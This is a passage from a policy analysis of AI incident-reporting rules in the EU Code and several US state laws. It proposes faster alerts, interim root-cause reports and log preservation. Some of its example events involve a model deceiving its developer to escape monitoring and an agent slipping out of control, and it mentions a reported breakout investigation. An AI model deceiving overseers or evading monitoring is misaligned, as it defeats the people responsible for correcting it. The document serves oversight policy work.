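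These deadlines apply to fewer events than the Code's, although they look stricter. Arnold and Llerena explain that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury in some cases to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in others. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

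The table applies the definitions to four invented events.

| Event | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies model weights, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| A user dies after following a chatbot's advice | 10 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A developer loses control of an agent, which causes a death | 10 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts more lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
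| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which shows a materially increased catastrophic risk but harms nobody | No report, unless it is also a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours |

In the last case, the state laws cover an event that the Code may miss. But the company has to do much of the root cause analysis before it knows whether it must report. To call a model's behaviour deceptive, the company's staff may have to work out what the model was trying to do. In the case of Kimi K2 Thinking, this took investigators a series of careful experiments. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting should produce such information, and that a law should not require companies to have it before they report. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

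The Code avoids most of this problem, because reasonable suspicion is enough and a company does not have to classify its model's motives. It also requires a fuller account than the American laws do. Arnold and Llerena describe the state reports as little more than a date and a brief summary, so a state official who wanted to know the cause would have to investigate separately. The American laws therefore show that legislators consider 72 hours long enough for a short notice, but not how long a root cause analysis should take.

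### Other ways to sort incidents

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, how far the reporter's identity is protected, and what the recipient does next. Deadline length is not one of them. Under their framework, the Code is a mandatory scheme with one kind of reporter, mostly for harm that has already happened, however long its deadlines are.

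Their case studies include several alternatives. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. An equivalent for AI might be a voluntary channel for reporting near misses, kept separate from the staff who prepare fines. Companies could then describe a failure while its cause was still uncertain, with less fear of being penalised for an early guess. However, this would mean running a second system, and some firms would probably try to send it cases that belonged in the mandatory one.

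OpenAI's voluntary disclosure framework allows more time for cases that need more investigation. Fried and Sabin report that the company will publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones that involve third parties, will take longer, with no stated limit.

This arrangement gives investigators realistic deadlines, but it is slowest for cases that involve a third party, even though those are the cases in which someone outside the company may still be in danger and need a warning. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before such an investigation ends, but it does not commit to doing so. The Code bases its deadlines on the type of harm, with a firm date for the initial warning in the gravest cases and a vague one for explaining the cause. A combined approach would keep the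 Code's deadlines for initial reports and add a firm one for reporting the cause.

### What four changes would cost

The AI Office could require companies to send a short alert within 24 hours of learning of an incident in the two most urgent categories, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches. The company would name the model and the suspected harm, state whether the event was still going on, and give a telephone number. Large companies could manage this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had on-call rotations for incidents, and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. In November 2025, however, the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

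The main drawback would be false alarms. If 15 providers each sent two a month, the AI Office would receive 360 a year, about one a day. It would also need staff on duty at weekends, or an alert sent on Friday night would go unread until Monday. These drawbacks seem acceptable for alerts about stolen weights.

The Code could require signatories to submit a provisional root cause analysis 60 days after the initial report, whether or not they had resolved the incident. It would list the explanations still under consideration, the tests completed and the evidence missing. In the hospital example, it would have been due on 2 May, eight weeks before the final report and about three weeks after the staff finished their analysis. OpenAI published its explanation of the Hugging Face breach in less than 60 days, and preliminary reports in aviation are due within 30 days.

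A smaller provider might struggle to meet a 60-day deadline, and some provisional explanations would be wrong. The AI Office would also have another document to read. It could reduce all three problems by letting the provider include the explanation in its second four-weekly update and allowing a short extension on request.

The Code's five-year retention rule does not protect logs that nobody has yet connected to an incident. A new rule could require a Signatory that receives a credible allegation to immediately stop deleting relevant logs and keep the model version involved. Because the reporting period starts later, this would preserve evidence while the company was still looking for a link to the incident.

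Pausing the deletion of stored conversations is probably the cheapest change and the one that would help the analysis most. Storage costs money, and a broad pause would keep private conversations unrelated to the incident, which is hard to justify under the GDPR. The company could limit the pause to one customer, one model version and a few weeks. The pause would not recover conversations from customers who had opted out of storage.

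The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the Code has no rule on when an incident should lead to such an evaluation. Evaluations could be reserved for the worst incidents, such as those with several deaths or a model that attacked other organisations. Arnold and Llerena also see a role for third-party auditors after events like the Hugging Face breach. Each investigation might cost hundreds of thousands of euros in computing alone, and few people have both the skills and independence from the companies. A Signatory that expected an investigation might also write a more guarded initial report.

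In the United States, authorities have used legal compulsion instead. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then served an investigative subpoena for more detail on the security of its models. The subpoena came more than two months after the Hugging Face breach. Neither a subpoena nor an outside investigator can recover logs that a company deleted in the meantime, so a rule on investigators would achieve much less without the rule on preservation.
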